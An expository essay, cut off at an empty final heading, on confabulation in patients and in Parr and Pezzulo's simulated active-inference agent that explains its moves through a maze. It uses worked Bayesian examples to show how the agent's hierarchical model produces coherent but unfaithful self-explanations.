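# Confabulated self-explanations in hierarchical generative models, and how higher-level evidence revises them

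## Layered generative models and what confabulation means

Confabulation is a false or ungrounded account given without any intention to deceive. Neurologists first used the word for the invented memories of patients with amnesia. Psychologists and philosophers now also use it for the false reasons that people, many of them healthy, give for what they have just done. The Berlin physician Albert Moll recorded a case in *Hypnotism* in the late nineteenth century. Moll told a hypnotised man that when he woke he was to take a flower-pot from the window-sill, wrap it in cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it three times. The man woke and did so. When Moll asked why, he said that he had wrapped the pot because it was cold and the plant might die, put it on the sofa because the sofa was near the fire, and bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea.

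The man was unaware of the instruction that had caused his act. He knew what he had done and why people generally move plants, and he inferred a reason from that. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, Parr and Pezzulo (2021) treat all self-explanation as this kind of inference. They built a simulated agent that explains its moves through a maze and invents an explanation when it has made no moves. Whether the explainer is a hypnotised man, a neurological patient or a program, it matters what evidence the explaining part had about the cause of the behaviour, and whether later revision made the account truer or only more consistent.

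### Inferring a cause from its effects

A generative model describes how hidden causes produce the data a system receives. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, define it as a joint probability distribution over data *s* and causes *c*. This distribution is the product of the prior, p(c), which is the probability of each cause before any data arrive, and the likelihood, p(s | c), which is the probability of the data given that cause. The model is called generative because these two factors can be used to pick a cause and generate the data it would tend to produce.

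Perception and explanation have to run the other way, from data back to causes, and this is harder because one effect can have many causes. Bayes' rule gives the best available substitute for a true inverse:

p(c | s) = p(s | c) p(c) / p(s)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a cause given the data. The divisor p(s) is the total probability of the data across all causes, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

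A man finds himself in his hallway with his coat on and cannot remember why. He puts his coat on to walk the dog seven times in ten and to post a letter three times in ten, so the priors are 0.7 and 0.3. Then he notices a letter in his hand. He holds a letter on 90 per cent of his trips to the postbox and, through absent-mindedness, on 10 per cent of his walks with the dog. Prior times likelihood is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the postbox and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the dog. Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives posteriors of about 0.79 for the postbox and 0.21 for the dog, so he now thinks he was more likely going to post the letter than walk the dog.

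Without the letter, and with nothing else in the hallway that bears on the question, the likelihoods are equal and cancel, so the posterior equals the prior, 0.7 for the dog. If he has to name a reason, he will name the dog. If he had in fact come to post a letter and left it on the desk, his answer is false, even though every step of the calculation was correct. The calculation also gave a 0.3 probability that the dog was not the reason, but he leaves out that uncertainty when he states only the likeliest answer.

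When there are many possible causes, the sum p(s) is too large to compute, so practical systems approximate the posterior. The models Parr and Pezzulo use do this by minimising free energy, a quantity that falls as the approximation gets closer to the true posterior, though approximating the posterior does not supply missing data.

### Levels, timescales and precision

In a hierarchical model, the man's prior of 0.7 comes from the level, or layer, above. Higher levels change more slowly and predict whole sequences at the level below. In reading, for example, a sentence stays the same over several words, and a word stays the same over several letters. One step of the slow level, called an epoch, therefore spans many steps of the fast one. In the maze simulation, the fast level represents single moves and words, while the slow level represents whether the agent is solving the maze, hearing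 a question or answering it.

We can add a slower level to the hallway example by supposing that four mornings in five are ordinary and the fifth is for errands. The probability that the coat means a dog walk is 0.8 on ordinary mornings and 0.3 on errand mornings. The average over both kinds is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is the 0.7 he started from. But if he knows that this is an errand morning, his prior for the dog falls to 0.3, and an empty-handed man will now report just as sincerely that he was going to post a letter. An empirical prior is one that a lower level receives from the current beliefs of the level above. Unlike a fixed prior, it changes whenever those beliefs change.

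Evidence also passes up the hierarchy. A letter in the hand has probability 0.66 on errand mornings and 0.26 on ordinary ones, so finding it raises the probability of an errand morning from 0.20 to about 0.39. This revised belief then becomes a new empirical prior for the level below, so if the man finds himself in his coat again an hour later, he will favour the postbox explanation more than he did before.

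Predictive coding is one proposal for how a network of neurons could carry out this exchange. Each level sends down a prediction of the activity below it. The lower level compares the prediction with what actually arrives and sends up only the difference, called the prediction error. The higher level uses this error to correct itself.

The right size of the correction depends on precision, the confidence given to a signal or belief. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) defines precision as the inverse of the variance. For bell-shaped distributions, the posterior estimate is an average of the prior estimate and the data, weighted by their precisions. For example, if someone believes it is 9:10 and glimpses a clock that shows 9:30, the error is twenty minutes. If the belief and the glimpse are equally precise, the new estimate is 9:20. If the glimpse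 is three times as precise as the belief, the new estimate is 9:25, and if it is a third as precise, 9:15.

Misjudging the precision, or reliability, of a signal can do more damage than getting a fact wrong. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. When a garage finds no fault but the light keeps flashing, the driver starts to suspect the garage, and then the guide that recommended it. These suspicions are reasonable for someone who trusts the light, but they look slightly paranoid to anyone who has never seen it.

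Predictive processing is the theory that brains work in this way throughout, forming predictions at many levels and reducing precision-weighted errors. Active inference adds that an animal can reduce these errors either by revising its beliefs or by acting so that its data match them. Neuroscientists dispute both theories. Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding*, reviewed recordings of spiking neurons and concluded that early and middle sensory areas do not send up genuine prediction errors, as the classical theory requires; signals of a broken pattern appeared late, chiefly in prefrontal cortex. Other critics doubt that active inference makes predictions distinctive enough to test, although *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) counts it as falsifiable and points to recent attempts to distinguish it from its rivals. The dispute doesn't change how a simulation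 behaves, which follows from its equations, but it does affect how much we can learn about patients from it.

### From false memories to false reasons

Korsakoff described confabulation in amnesic patients in 1889, according to Psychiatric Times. The German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke began using the technical term in the early 1900s for their patients' false memory reports, according to the philosopher William Hirstein's *Introduction* to a collection of studies on the subject. Hirstein gives the example of a man who retired twenty years ago but, when asked what he did yesterday, says he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. Over the following decades, clinicians extended the term to patients with no obvious memory disorder, including split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and people who deny that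 they are blind or paralysed.

The traditional definition of a confabulation was a false report about a memory, and Hirstein criticizes every part of it. A patient who has named the wrong weekday four times and then happens to say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday is still confabulating. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* makes the same objection, that the same faulty process can produce a true or a false answer. A confabulation doesn't have to be verbal either, since researchers have applied the term to pointing and to drawings with invented details. Nor does it have to be about a memory, since even amnesic patients make up many of their stories on the spot, without drawing on any memory.

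Hirstein proposes an epistemic definition instead. A person confabulates when she makes an ill-grounded claim, believes it with confidence, and does not know that it is ill-grounded but should. A theory of two failures underlies this definition, and Langdon, in *Confabulation and delusion*, calls them a knowledge error and a checking error. Damage to memory or perception removes the information, and damage to the brain's executive processes, which normally test an answer before the person gives it, lets a bad answer through. The evidence for a separate checking error is fairly good, because patients whose damage is confined to the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, with the frontal lobes intact, freely admit that they cannot remember. The man in the hallway has a knowledge error once the letter is gone, but he would not confabulate if he noticed that his answer rested on habit alone and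 said that he had forgotten.

The "should know" condition fits confabulation after brain damage better than it fits confabulation in ordinary life. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, observes that healthy people who explain their choices are often unaware of the information that would correct them, and so are in no position to admit their ignorance. It is also unclear what a simulated agent should know. The looser definition, a false or ungrounded account given sincerely, covers all these cases, but it groups together failures with quite different causes. For a program, sincerity can only mean that its words express its current estimate. Parr and Pezzulo's agent is sincere in this limited sense, because it utters whichever word best fits its beliefs at the time.

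Some researchers reserve "confabulation" for false memories and reject its extension to explanations. They have a point, because a "memory" of an event that never happened is more like a hallucination than a bad explanation of a real event. The broad sense is useful when the question is how an explanation arises without access to the cause.

### Four neighbours of confabulation

A liar, unlike a confabulator, believes that what he says is false. Listeners can easily confuse the two because the difference lies in the speaker's beliefs. *Psychiatric Times* describes Mr A, a 73-year-old nursing-home resident who told stories about the staff, such as that they were sleeping with him. The aides called him a liar and a troublemaker. Two years earlier, an aneurysm of his anterior communicating artery, a small vessel at the base of the brain, had burst and left him with serious memory deficits. Hirstein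 lists this kind of damage among the defining causes of memory confabulation. Confabulation is therefore the better guess, though a man with a poor memory can also lie.

Hallucination is more closely related to confabulation. Parr and Pezzulo describe both as inference that data fail to constrain, about the outside world in hallucination and about why one acted in confabulation. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado reports a patient in whom the two are hard to tell apart. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain made the patient turn the head and slowly shift the body, as if searching for something. Delgado's team repeated the stimulation six times on two days, and each time the patient regarded the movement as spontaneous and gave a reason for it, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise." Delgado could not tell whether the current had produced a movement that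 the patient then justified, or a hallucination that the patient then acted on. If the current made the patient hear a noise, "I heard a noise" was a correct explanation of the movement. The variety of the answers is only weak evidence that the patient invented them afterwards, because the current could also have produced a different hallucination each time.

Another of Delgado's patients, whose right hand closed into a fist under stimulation, knew at once that the movement was involuntary. After trying and failing to hold the fingers straight, the patient said, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will." Bayes' rule may explain why the two patients differed. People look around for many everyday reasons, all with reasonably high prior probabilities, but very few everyday reasons predict a fist that closes despite the person's effort to keep it open. Moll also thought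 that a subject's answer depended partly on how absurd the suggested act was, and he warned against assuming that subjects usually invent reasons.

A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it, whether or not anybody asks about it, while a confabulation is typically an answer to a question and may not outlast the conversation. Patients with Capgras syndrome have the delusion that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. If one of them is asked why a stranger would pose as his father, he may suggest, in an example of Hirstein's, that his father paid the man to look after him. This looks like a confabulation produced to support the delusion. If he still insists on the payment a month later, against all argument, his belief in it has become part of the delusion, though there is no sharp moment when this happens. Adams and colleagues would attribute the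 difference to precision. On their account, a delusion may begin as a reasonable explanation of signals that carry too much precision, and the explanation then gains so much precision itself that contrary evidence barely changes it.

Of the concepts close to confabulation, rationalisation is the hardest to distinguish from it, because the words can be identical. Bortolotti imagines shoppers who face four identical pairs of stockings, take the pair on the right, and all say that it was the brightest. Roberto chose it because of its position but gives brightness as the cause, so he confabulates. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she hears the question as a request to justify her choice. She rationalises by naming a respectable reason for choosing stockings, without claiming that it caused her choice. Sylvia did see the right-hand pair as the brightest and chose it for that reason,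 so she explains her choice correctly, although she is mistaken about the stockings. An experimenter cannot tell the three cases apart from the sentence alone, and needs to know what caused the choice and which question the speaker was trying to answer.

### Coherent accounts and faithful accounts

An account is coherent if its parts fit together, whether or not it is true, and faithful if it names the causes that actually produced the behaviour. Moll's flower-pot example can illustrate all four combinations of coherent or incoherent and faithful or unfaithful. The answer about the cold plant is a shortened version of what the man said, and the other three are made up.

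| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | "You told me to under hypnosis, and I felt I had to." | "It was cold, so I wrapped the plant up and put it near the fire." |
| **Incoherent** | "You told me to under hypnosis, though nobody has ever hypnotised me." | "The plant was too cold, so I moved it to cool it down." |

In the bottom-left cell, the speaker's account includes both the true cause and a belief that contradicts it. He can make the account coherent and keep it faithful by giving up the belief that nobody has hypnotised him. He can also make it coherent by giving up the instruction and finding another reason for wrapping the plant, but then he loses the true cause. Without further evidence, the choice depends on the priors, which favour the wrong repair because people rarely act on commands they have forgotten.

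A hierarchical model faces the same danger. Its higher level gives low probability to combinations of events that do not belong together, so its beliefs tend to settle on a coherent story. Comparing the parts of the story with one another is enough to establish that it is coherent, but the model needs some trace of what actually happened to establish that it is correct.

Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient with a memory impairment from frontal damage. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children, but then says he has been married for four months, when the true figure is thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he replies that they are adopted. This repairs the contradiction in the wrong way, by adding a second false belief instead of correcting the first.

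Listeners can't be relied on to notice a confabulation either. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist why he was waiting for a brain scan. MG said he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to neurology, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him for the scan. The friend did not exist, but the story accounted for the hospital, the neurologist and the scan, and the radiologist suspected nothing. Only someone who already knew why MG was there could have caught the error.

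## A simulated maze agent that explains what it did

Parr and Pezzulo set out to show what it would take for a machine to understand its own behaviour. Under their working definition, which an observer can check, a machine understands why it acted if, when asked, it can infer a reason and communicate it. They leave open whether such a machine really understands anything. The definition doesn't require the explanation to be true, so they use a separate concept, insight, for a correct inference about the causes of one's own behaviour.

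Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A scientist lists several hypotheses, works out what data each one predicts, and prefers the one whose predictions fit the data best. When an agent explains itself, the hypotheses are possible reasons for acting, and the data are the actions it took. Active inference allows for three types of reason, which Parr and Pezzulo illustrate with a meal out. We go to a restaurant because we are hungry and expect to be fed, read the menu to find out what there is, and order the same dish as last time out of habit.

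### The maze and the conversation

The agent begins at the centre of a maze with three arms. Either the left or the right arm holds a reward and the other holds something unpleasant, but the agent does not know which at first. The third arm contains a cue that shows where the reward is. The agent cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it, so it cannot correct a wrong guess. If it visits the cue first, it reaches the reward one move later but knows which way to go.

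Researchers had already used this T-maze to study how an agent balances exploring with collecting rewards. Parr and Pezzulo added a conversation after the maze, in which the agent is asked to explain either its first or its second move and then answers. Solving the maze, hearing the question and answering it take one epoch each.

The fast level of the agent's generative model covers whatever can change within an epoch. One part represents the maze, through the agent's location and the context, which is the side the reward is on. The agent's moves control its location but not the context. The other part represents sentences, using a method from *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2020), which simulated two agents playing a version of Twenty Questions. The method separates a sentence's form from its content, so the model doesn't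 need an entry for every combination of the two. In the maze agent, a form is a fixed order of words with gaps in it. A form that starts with "Please" is a question, and one that starts with "I" is an answer. The content is whatever fills the gaps, such as "first" or "second" in the question. A silent form goes with solving the maze.

During the two spoken epochs, the model fixes the agent's observations of the maze. Whatever the agent does, it observes itself at the centre with a neutral reward, so it can't navigate and talk at the same time.

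The slow level has states for the stage of the task, the first move, the second move, the location of the reward, and which move the question is about. The stage determines whether the agent should expect silence, a question or an answer. The two moves predict a policy, and the reward location predicts the context.

Together, the slow states also predict the content of the answer. If the agent is at the answering stage, the question is about the first move, and that move was to the cue, the model predicts that the gaps will contain "did not know", "explored" and "the cue". Parr and Pezzulo built these links between moves and reasons into the model, so the agent doesn't have to learn what counts as a reason.

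### Free energy at two levels

The agent forms its beliefs by minimising free energy. In the equations, *o* is the outcomes the agent observes, *s*₁ is the fast hidden states, *s*₂ is the slow ones and π is a policy at the fast level. P is a probability under the generative model, and Q is the agent's current belief, which approximates the posterior. D[Q ‖ P], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when they are the same. Angle brackets mean an average over the agent's beliefs.

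F₂(*o*) = D[Q(*s*₂) ‖ P(*s*₂)] + ⟨F₁(*o*, *s*₂)⟩

F₁(*o*, *s*₂) = D[Q(π) ‖ P(π | *s*₂)] + ⟨F₁(*o*, π, *s*₂)⟩

F₁(*o*, π, *s*₂) = D[Q(*s*₁ | π) ‖ P(*s*₁ | π, *s*₂)] − ⟨ln P(*o* | *s*₁)⟩

The last line gives a score, where lower is better, for a set of beliefs about locations and words under one policy and one slow state. The score rises as these beliefs depart from what the policy and the slow level predict, and falls as they account better for what the agent observed. The middle line averages this score over policies and adds a penalty for departing from the prior over policies. The top line does the same for the slow states. Each line contains the one below it, so a single quantity covers both levels, and a slow belief is better when it makes the fast events less surprising.

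The man in the hallway with a letter in his hand shows how the two parts of free energy trade off. If he keeps his prior of 0.7 for the dog and 0.3 for the postbox, the penalty for changing his belief is zero, but he explains the letter badly, and his free energy is 1.64. If he becomes certain of the postbox, he explains the letter well, but the penalty for moving away from his prior is large, and his free energy is 1.31. The posterior from Bayes' rule, 0.79 for the postbox, gives 1.08, the lowest value any belief can give.

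### Choosing a move

The prior over policies, P(π | *s*₂) in the middle line, combines habit with an assessment of what each policy would bring:

ln P(π | *s*₂) = ln E(π | *s*₂) − G(π | *s*₂) + constant

G(π | *s*₂) = D[Q(*o* | π) ‖ P(*o* | C)] + ⟨H[P(*o* | *s*₁)]⟩

E is the habit term, which biases the agent towards some policies depending on the slow states. G is the expected free energy, and policies with a low G are more probable. Its first part, risk, measures how far the outcomes expected under a policy differ from the preferred outcomes, which C specifies. Active inference treats a preference as a kind of expectation. For example, a mouse's model gives a high prior probability to finding cheese, and the mouse acts to make this happen. The second part, ambiguity, is the average entropy H, or uncertainty, of the outcomes when the hidden states are known. It penalises policies that lead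 to uninformative observations.

Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025), in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, prove that G can also be written as minus the sum of two benefits, the information a policy is expected to yield and how well its outcomes match the preferences. They work through a similar maze without the conversation. The correct arm gives the reward with probability 0.98 and a loss otherwise. The original demonstration of the maze used the same probability, according to the pymdp software tutorial *Active Inference Demo*. The preference values for reward, no reward and loss are 3, 2 and 1, and they work as logarithms in the results.

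Every first move satisfies the agent's preferences equally well on average. The centre and the cue arm each give 2 for certain, and a blind choice between left and right gives 3 or 1 with equal chances, which also averages 2. The moves differ in the information they provide. The cue removes all uncertainty about the context, which gives it an information value of ln 2, or 0.69. Entering an arm blind has a value of 0.60, because the outcome reveals the context almost as well, though too late to be of use. Staying in the centre provides no information. The policies that begin with the cue therefore have a total probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for each of the arms and 0.15 for the centre.

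After the cue has shown "right", the agent has nothing left to learn, so only its preferences matter. The right arm now scores 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.96, the centre and the cue arm each score 2, and the left arm scores 1.04. Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total gives 0.52 for the right arm, 0.20 each for the centre and the cue arm, and 0.08 for the left arm.

Van Oostrum and colleagues' agent picks a policy at random according to these probabilities, so it would often skip the cue. Parr and Pezzulo's agent follows whichever policy it considers most probable, so it visits the cue even when that policy is only slightly more probable. The maze suits a study of explanation because the agent makes its two moves for different reasons, the first to gain information and the second to reach an outcome it prefers. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* contrasts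 a simulated reaching task, in which the preference for a target determines most of the choices, with Twenty Questions, in which only information gain does.

### Choosing a word

When the agent moves, it changes a hidden state, its location, and the new location then changes what it observes. When it speaks, it produces an observation directly. Parr and Pezzulo have it choose the word that it most expects to hear, given its beliefs:

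next word = the *o* that maximises ⟨ln P(*o* | *s*₁)⟩

The average covers everything the agent believes about the form and content of the sentence at the next time step. If the agent is confident that it is answering a question about its first move and that this move was to the cue, it expects to hear "explored" at the right point in the sentence, and so it says the word. Parr and Pezzulo compare this to the active inference account of movement, in which the brain predicts the sensations of a movement and spinal reflexes produce them.

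Since one model both produces and interprets speech, the agent also hears its own answer and treats it as evidence. In their version of the speech model, Friston and colleagues note that an agent doesn't know whether its beliefs are its own or come from an external narrator. This is harmless as long as the agent has a good memory of what it did.

The agent states only its likeliest answer and does not report how uncertain it is. It also cannot say "I don't know", because Parr and Pezzulo did not include that answer, assuming that someone who has acted in a particular way normally believes they know why.

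### One run from start to finish

Parr and Pezzulo report two simulations in which the agent behaves identically in the maze but then hears a different question in each. The table shows the simulation in which the question is about the agent's second move.

| Moment | True location | Belief about the reward | What changes at the slow level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, step 1 | Centre | Left and right equally likely | Nothing yet |
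| Maze, step 2 | Cue arm | On the right | Nothing yet |
| Maze, step 3 | Right arm, with the reward | On the right | After this epoch: first move to the cue, second move to the right arm, reward on the right |
| Question | Centre | On the right | After this epoch: the question is about the second move |
| Answer | Centre | On the right | The stored beliefs supply the words |

At step 1 the agent expects to follow one of the many policies that begin with the cue, without favouring any of them. The cue resolves the agent's uncertainty about the context, and one policy, cue and then right arm, becomes the most probable. The agent carries it out, observes itself in each of the two places, and becomes confident that it has followed this policy.

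The slow level revises its beliefs only after the fast level has finished its own updates for the epoch. This order relies on the assumption that the two timescales differ enough for the model to treat them as approximately independent. At the end of the maze epoch, the slow level infers the moves and the reward location from the fast level's updated beliefs. The slow level's beliefs then become empirical priors for the fast level, so the agent starts the question epoch already knowing what it did and where the reward was. When it hears the word "second", it works out which move the question is about. This information also passes up to the slow level and returns as a prior for the answer.

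When asked about its first move, the agent answers that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored by going to the cue. When asked about its second, it answers that it knew where the reward was, so it went to the right arm to find it. The simulation records the agent's beliefs at the time of each move, so anyone can check these answers. The agent was uncertain about the reward's location at step 1 and certain at step 2. Both answers are coherent and true, and they meet Parr and Pezzulo's definition of a simple form of understanding.

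The slow level kept only a summary of the episode, two moves and a location, which was all the answers required. The agent could not have answered a question about anything else that happened in the maze, because it lacked both the memory and the vocabulary.

### Replay

The agent stays at the centre of the maze while it listens and answers. In the first few time steps of both spoken epochs, however, its beliefs about its location move from the centre to the cue arm and then to the right arm, the order in which it visited them. Its beliefs about the reward do not return to their initial state, because it now knows from the first step that the reward is on the right.

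Parr and Pezzulo did not design the model to do this. They explain it in terms of the likelihood and the prior, the two parts of any Bayesian inference. During the spoken epochs, the maze observations stay the same whatever the agent does, so they carry no information about its location. If they were informative, the agent would see that it was at the centre and believe it. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026), who reuse the model to study memory in *The active construction of past episodes*, compare this loss of information to closing one's eyes to recall something.

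With muted senses alone, the agent would have only vague expectations about where it might be. The particular sequence comes from the slow level, which has inferred the two moves and passes them down through the habit term E. E can bias the agent towards a familiar policy in the maze epoch, and in the later epochs it carries the memory of what the agent did, because a confident belief about the two moves makes one policy far more probable than the rest.

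Rodents show a similar kind of replay. Hippocampal cells that fire in sequence as an animal passes through a series of places can later repeat the sequence, and Parr and Pezzulo suggest that brains may use mechanisms like those in their model. They cite an experiment in which Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity during which replay often occurs, and found that the animals became worse at choosing a path from memory. This is evidence that replay has a function in the animal, but it has a much smaller role in the model. The agent's words depend directly on the slow states, which also produce the replayed locations. Switching off the replay without changing the slow states should therefore leave the agent's answer the same.

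The simulation also bears on Mahr and Csibra's theory that episodic memory, the memory of particular events at particular times and places, developed together with the ability to tell others about the past. Parr and Pezzulo think their result gives this theory some support, since they built an agent to explain its actions and found a primitive episodic memory in it. The support is modest, because an agent that must answer questions about its earlier moves has to keep some record of them, but so does an agent that uses earlier moves to plan better ones. The simulation doesn't show which need came first in evolution.

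### Whether the stated reason is a cause

An explanation of one's own behaviour is meant to name a cause, but Bayes' rule alone can't identify one. With the right inputs, the rule can give the probability of a letter in the hand given a trip to the postbox, or of the trip given the letter, but it doesn't show which causes the other. Parr and Pezzulo discuss this problem using the work of Judea Pearl, who defines causes by what happens when someone intervenes.

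Pearl writes P(*y* | do(*x*)) for the probability of *y* when somebody sets *x* from outside rather than observes it. When the man in the hallway found a letter in his hand, his probability that he had come to post one rose from 0.3 to 0.79. If his wife puts a letter in his hand while he stands there, that probability should stay at 0.3, because holding a letter now doesn't cause the earlier intention. Sending him to the postbox, however, does make it likely that he will be holding a letter. Pearl's hierarchy ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, from association to intervention to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened otherwise.

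Parr and Pezzulo argue that their model reaches the level of intervention for the agent's locations, because it treats the policy as determining where the agent goes and not the reverse. The agent's spoken explanation, however, does not depend on the policy once the slow states are given, so the two are related only as effects of the same slow states. They add that the explanation held at the slow level does cause the policy it is supposed to explain.

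This is true of the generative model, in which the slow states come first and predict the policy, but it is a less convincing description of the run. When the agent set off for the cue, its slow level had not yet inferred any moves. The agent went there because G favoured an informative move, and the slow level inferred "first move to the cue" afterwards. That inference also identifies only the move, not the reason for it. The reason was the agent's uncertainty at the time, which none of the slow states records. The fast states that stand for phrases such as "did not know" stay undecided throughout the maze epoch. The model links those words to a first move to the cue, which is why the agent says that it did not know.

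We could test this by telling the agent from the start that the reward is on the right, then using a strong habit term to send it to the cue anyway. Given the links that Parr and Pezzulo describe, it should still answer that it did not know where the reward was and explored, which would be false. They did not run this test. In their simulations, the answer is true because the agent remembers its moves correctly and the usual reason for visiting the cue in this maze was also the actual one. Moll's hypnotised man explained himself in much the same way, but his act had an unusual cause.

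For the counterfactual level, Parr and Pezzulo rely on the agent working out what it would believe under each policy. Counterfactuals in Pearl's sense require more, because one must start from what actually happened and work out how it would have differed, whereas the agent compares its policies before it acts. Still, the agent can represent in detail a journey it has not made, which allows it to explain such a journey too.

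## The same agent asked to explain moves it never made

Parr and Pezzulo also ran the agent without the maze. The simulation begins with the question, so the agent is asked to explain a move before it has made any, and it has two epochs to answer instead of one. Because its model assumes that a question always comes after a maze, the agent cannot conclude that there was no maze, and it treats the gap in its memory as uncertainty about which moves it made.

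An agent that had solved the maze and then forgotten it completely would be in the same position. Parr and Pezzulo point out that the simulation fits either description, and the agent cannot tell which applies to it. In both cases it can draw only on its general expectations about how it behaves in mazes and, once it starts to speak, on what it has already said.

### A contradiction and its repair

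When the question epoch begins, the agent has the same beliefs about its moves and the reward as at the start of a real run. It is confident that it started in the centre. By the third time step it thinks it slightly more likely that it is somewhere else, because most of the policies it finds plausible lead away from the centre. The left and right arms also become more probable over time, since the agent can enter them but cannot leave. An agent that moved at random among the four places would be in one of these arms with probability 1/2 after one move and 3/4 after two.

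As the arms become more probable, so do the policies that lead to them. This may be why the agent doesn't describe its usual behaviour. In a real run, it goes to the cue when it starts with the same beliefs, so a visit to the cue would have been a sensible guess about what it had done.

Instead, the agent's first answer is, in effect, that it did not know where the reward was, that the reward was on the left, and that it went straight to the left arm to find it. This makes little sense, because someone who goes straight to a thing usually knows where it is. In the agent's model, too, a move that ends at the reward is evidence that the agent knew where the reward was, so the answer is incoherent even by the agent's own standards.

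The assumption is rather strong for this maze, because an agent that picks an arm blindly finds the reward about half the time. An agent that got lucky might say it had known where to go, even if it remembered its move perfectly. The problem doesn't arise in Parr and Pezzulo's runs of the full task, because the agent visits the cue first.

In the second answer, the agent says that it guessed where the reward was and got it wrong. It keeps two claims from its first answer, that it did not know and that the reward was on the left, but drops the claim that it went to the reward. If the reward was on the left and the agent guessed wrong, it must have gone into the right arm, so the agent has changed its account of what it did to fit its account of what it knew. The second answer is coherent but no truer than the first. Henry repaired his story in a similar way when he said that his four children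 were adopted.

The agent's whole story depends on the word "left", which it probably chose almost at random. Nothing in the maze's design favours the left arm over the right, and the agent gave the two arms similar probabilities until it said the word. By the second answer, though, the agent treats "left" as a fact about the maze. A listener who heard only that answer would have little reason to doubt it. It even sounds candid, since the agent admits to a mistake.

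### Filling one gap at a time

The agent's answer has four gaps to fill: whether it knew, which side the reward was on, what it did and where it went. The fast level has a separate belief about each gap, and only the slow level connects them. After a real run, the slow level has a definite combination of moves and reward location in memory and sends down a confident prediction for every gap, so the words fit together even though the agent chooses them separately.

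The agent has no maze to remember, so its slow level has no definite combination to send. Each gap in the sentence receives a mixture of the words that go with many combinations, weighted by how probable each combination is. The agent says the most likely word at each gap. It doesn't check whether that word goes with the same combination as the word in the previous gap, because the slow level revises its beliefs only at the end of the epoch.

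Meanwhile, the agent hears each word as it speaks and becomes more confident about that gap, which we can see in its beliefs about the reward. At the third time step of the first answer, it has heard itself say that it did not know but has not yet said "left", and its beliefs about the two arms are still similar. The model uses a single state for both the word in this gap and the side the reward is on, so hearing "left" directly changes the agent's beliefs about the maze, much as seeing the cue point left would.

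At the end of the epoch, the slow level receives the updated beliefs about all the gaps and infers the moves and reward location that best account for them. No combination fits the contradictory answer well, so it selects one that explains most of the words. It sends this combination down as the empirical prior for the second answer, which gives the gaps consistent predictions. Parr and Pezzulo compare the first answer to the disjointed movements that an earlier model of motor control produced after Parr and three other researchers damaged the connection between its levels.

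### A worked example with four stories

The following numbers are our own illustration, not results from the simulation. To keep the arithmetic short, we give the answer only two gaps, one for whether the agent knew where the reward was and one for where the agent went. The agent considers four stories, whose probabilities are in the second column of the table.

| Story | Before speaking | Chance of hearing "did not know" and "left" | After hearing both |
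|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, went to the cue | 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Did not know, went right | 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Knew, went left | 0.35 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 0.23 |
| Did not know, went left | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.810 | 0.59 |

To fill the first gap, the agent adds up the probabilities of the stories in which it did not know. The total is 0.65, against 0.35 for the story in which it knew, so it says "did not know". For the second gap, the cue has a probability of 0.25, the right arm 0.30 and the left arm 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, so it says "left". Each answer is the most likely one for its own gap, but the story that combines them has a probability of only 0.10, the lowest of the four.

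The agent then hears what it said. Suppose it treats each word as 90 per cent reliable, with the wrong words sharing the remaining 10 per cent. If the true story were that it knew and went left, it would expect to hear "did not know" with probability 0.1 and "left" with probability 0.9, which gives 0.09 for the pair. The other entries in the third column are calculated the same way, except that each wrong place has probability 0.05 because there are two. Multiplying the second column by the third and dividing by the total, 0.137, gives the last column. The story that started at 0.10 is now the most probable, at 0.59.

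If the agent answers again, it adds up the new probabilities and gets 0.77 for "did not know" and 0.82 for "left". It says the same words, but they now express the story it considers most probable, a blind guess at the left arm. Hearing them a second time would raise that story's probability to 0.94. In the actual simulation, the agent resolved the contradiction differently. It concluded that it had guessed wrong, because its model also included the reward's location, and in that model success was evidence of knowledge. In both cases, the slow level adopts a joint story that it didn't have when the agent began to speak.

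We can separate the contradiction from the falsehood by changing how the agent picks its words. If it chose a whole story at once, it would choose the most likely one, in which it knew and went left. If it still spoke one word at a time but revised all its beliefs after each word, it would first say "did not know". The right arm would then have a probability of 0.44, the cue 0.36 and the left arm 0.20, so it would say "right" next. Both answers are coherent but false, because the agent went nowhere. Better coordination between the levels would have prevented the contradiction, but the agent would still have needed a record of what happened to answer truthfully.

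Now suppose the agent clearly remembers going to the cue without knowing where the reward was. It gives this story a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The total is 0.99 for "did not know" and 0.97 for "the cue", so the agent chooses the right pair even though it still fills the gaps separately. Hearing the answer raises the story's probability to 0.999, and the slow level has no error to correct.

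The memory doesn't have to be this strong to prevent a conflict. If one story has a probability above one half, each of its words must also have a probability above one half, so filling the gaps separately will always produce that story. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a journey it never made would also describe that journey without contradicting itself. A coherent first answer therefore suggests that the agent is confident in its memory, but the memory may still be false.

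### Hearing oneself as evidence

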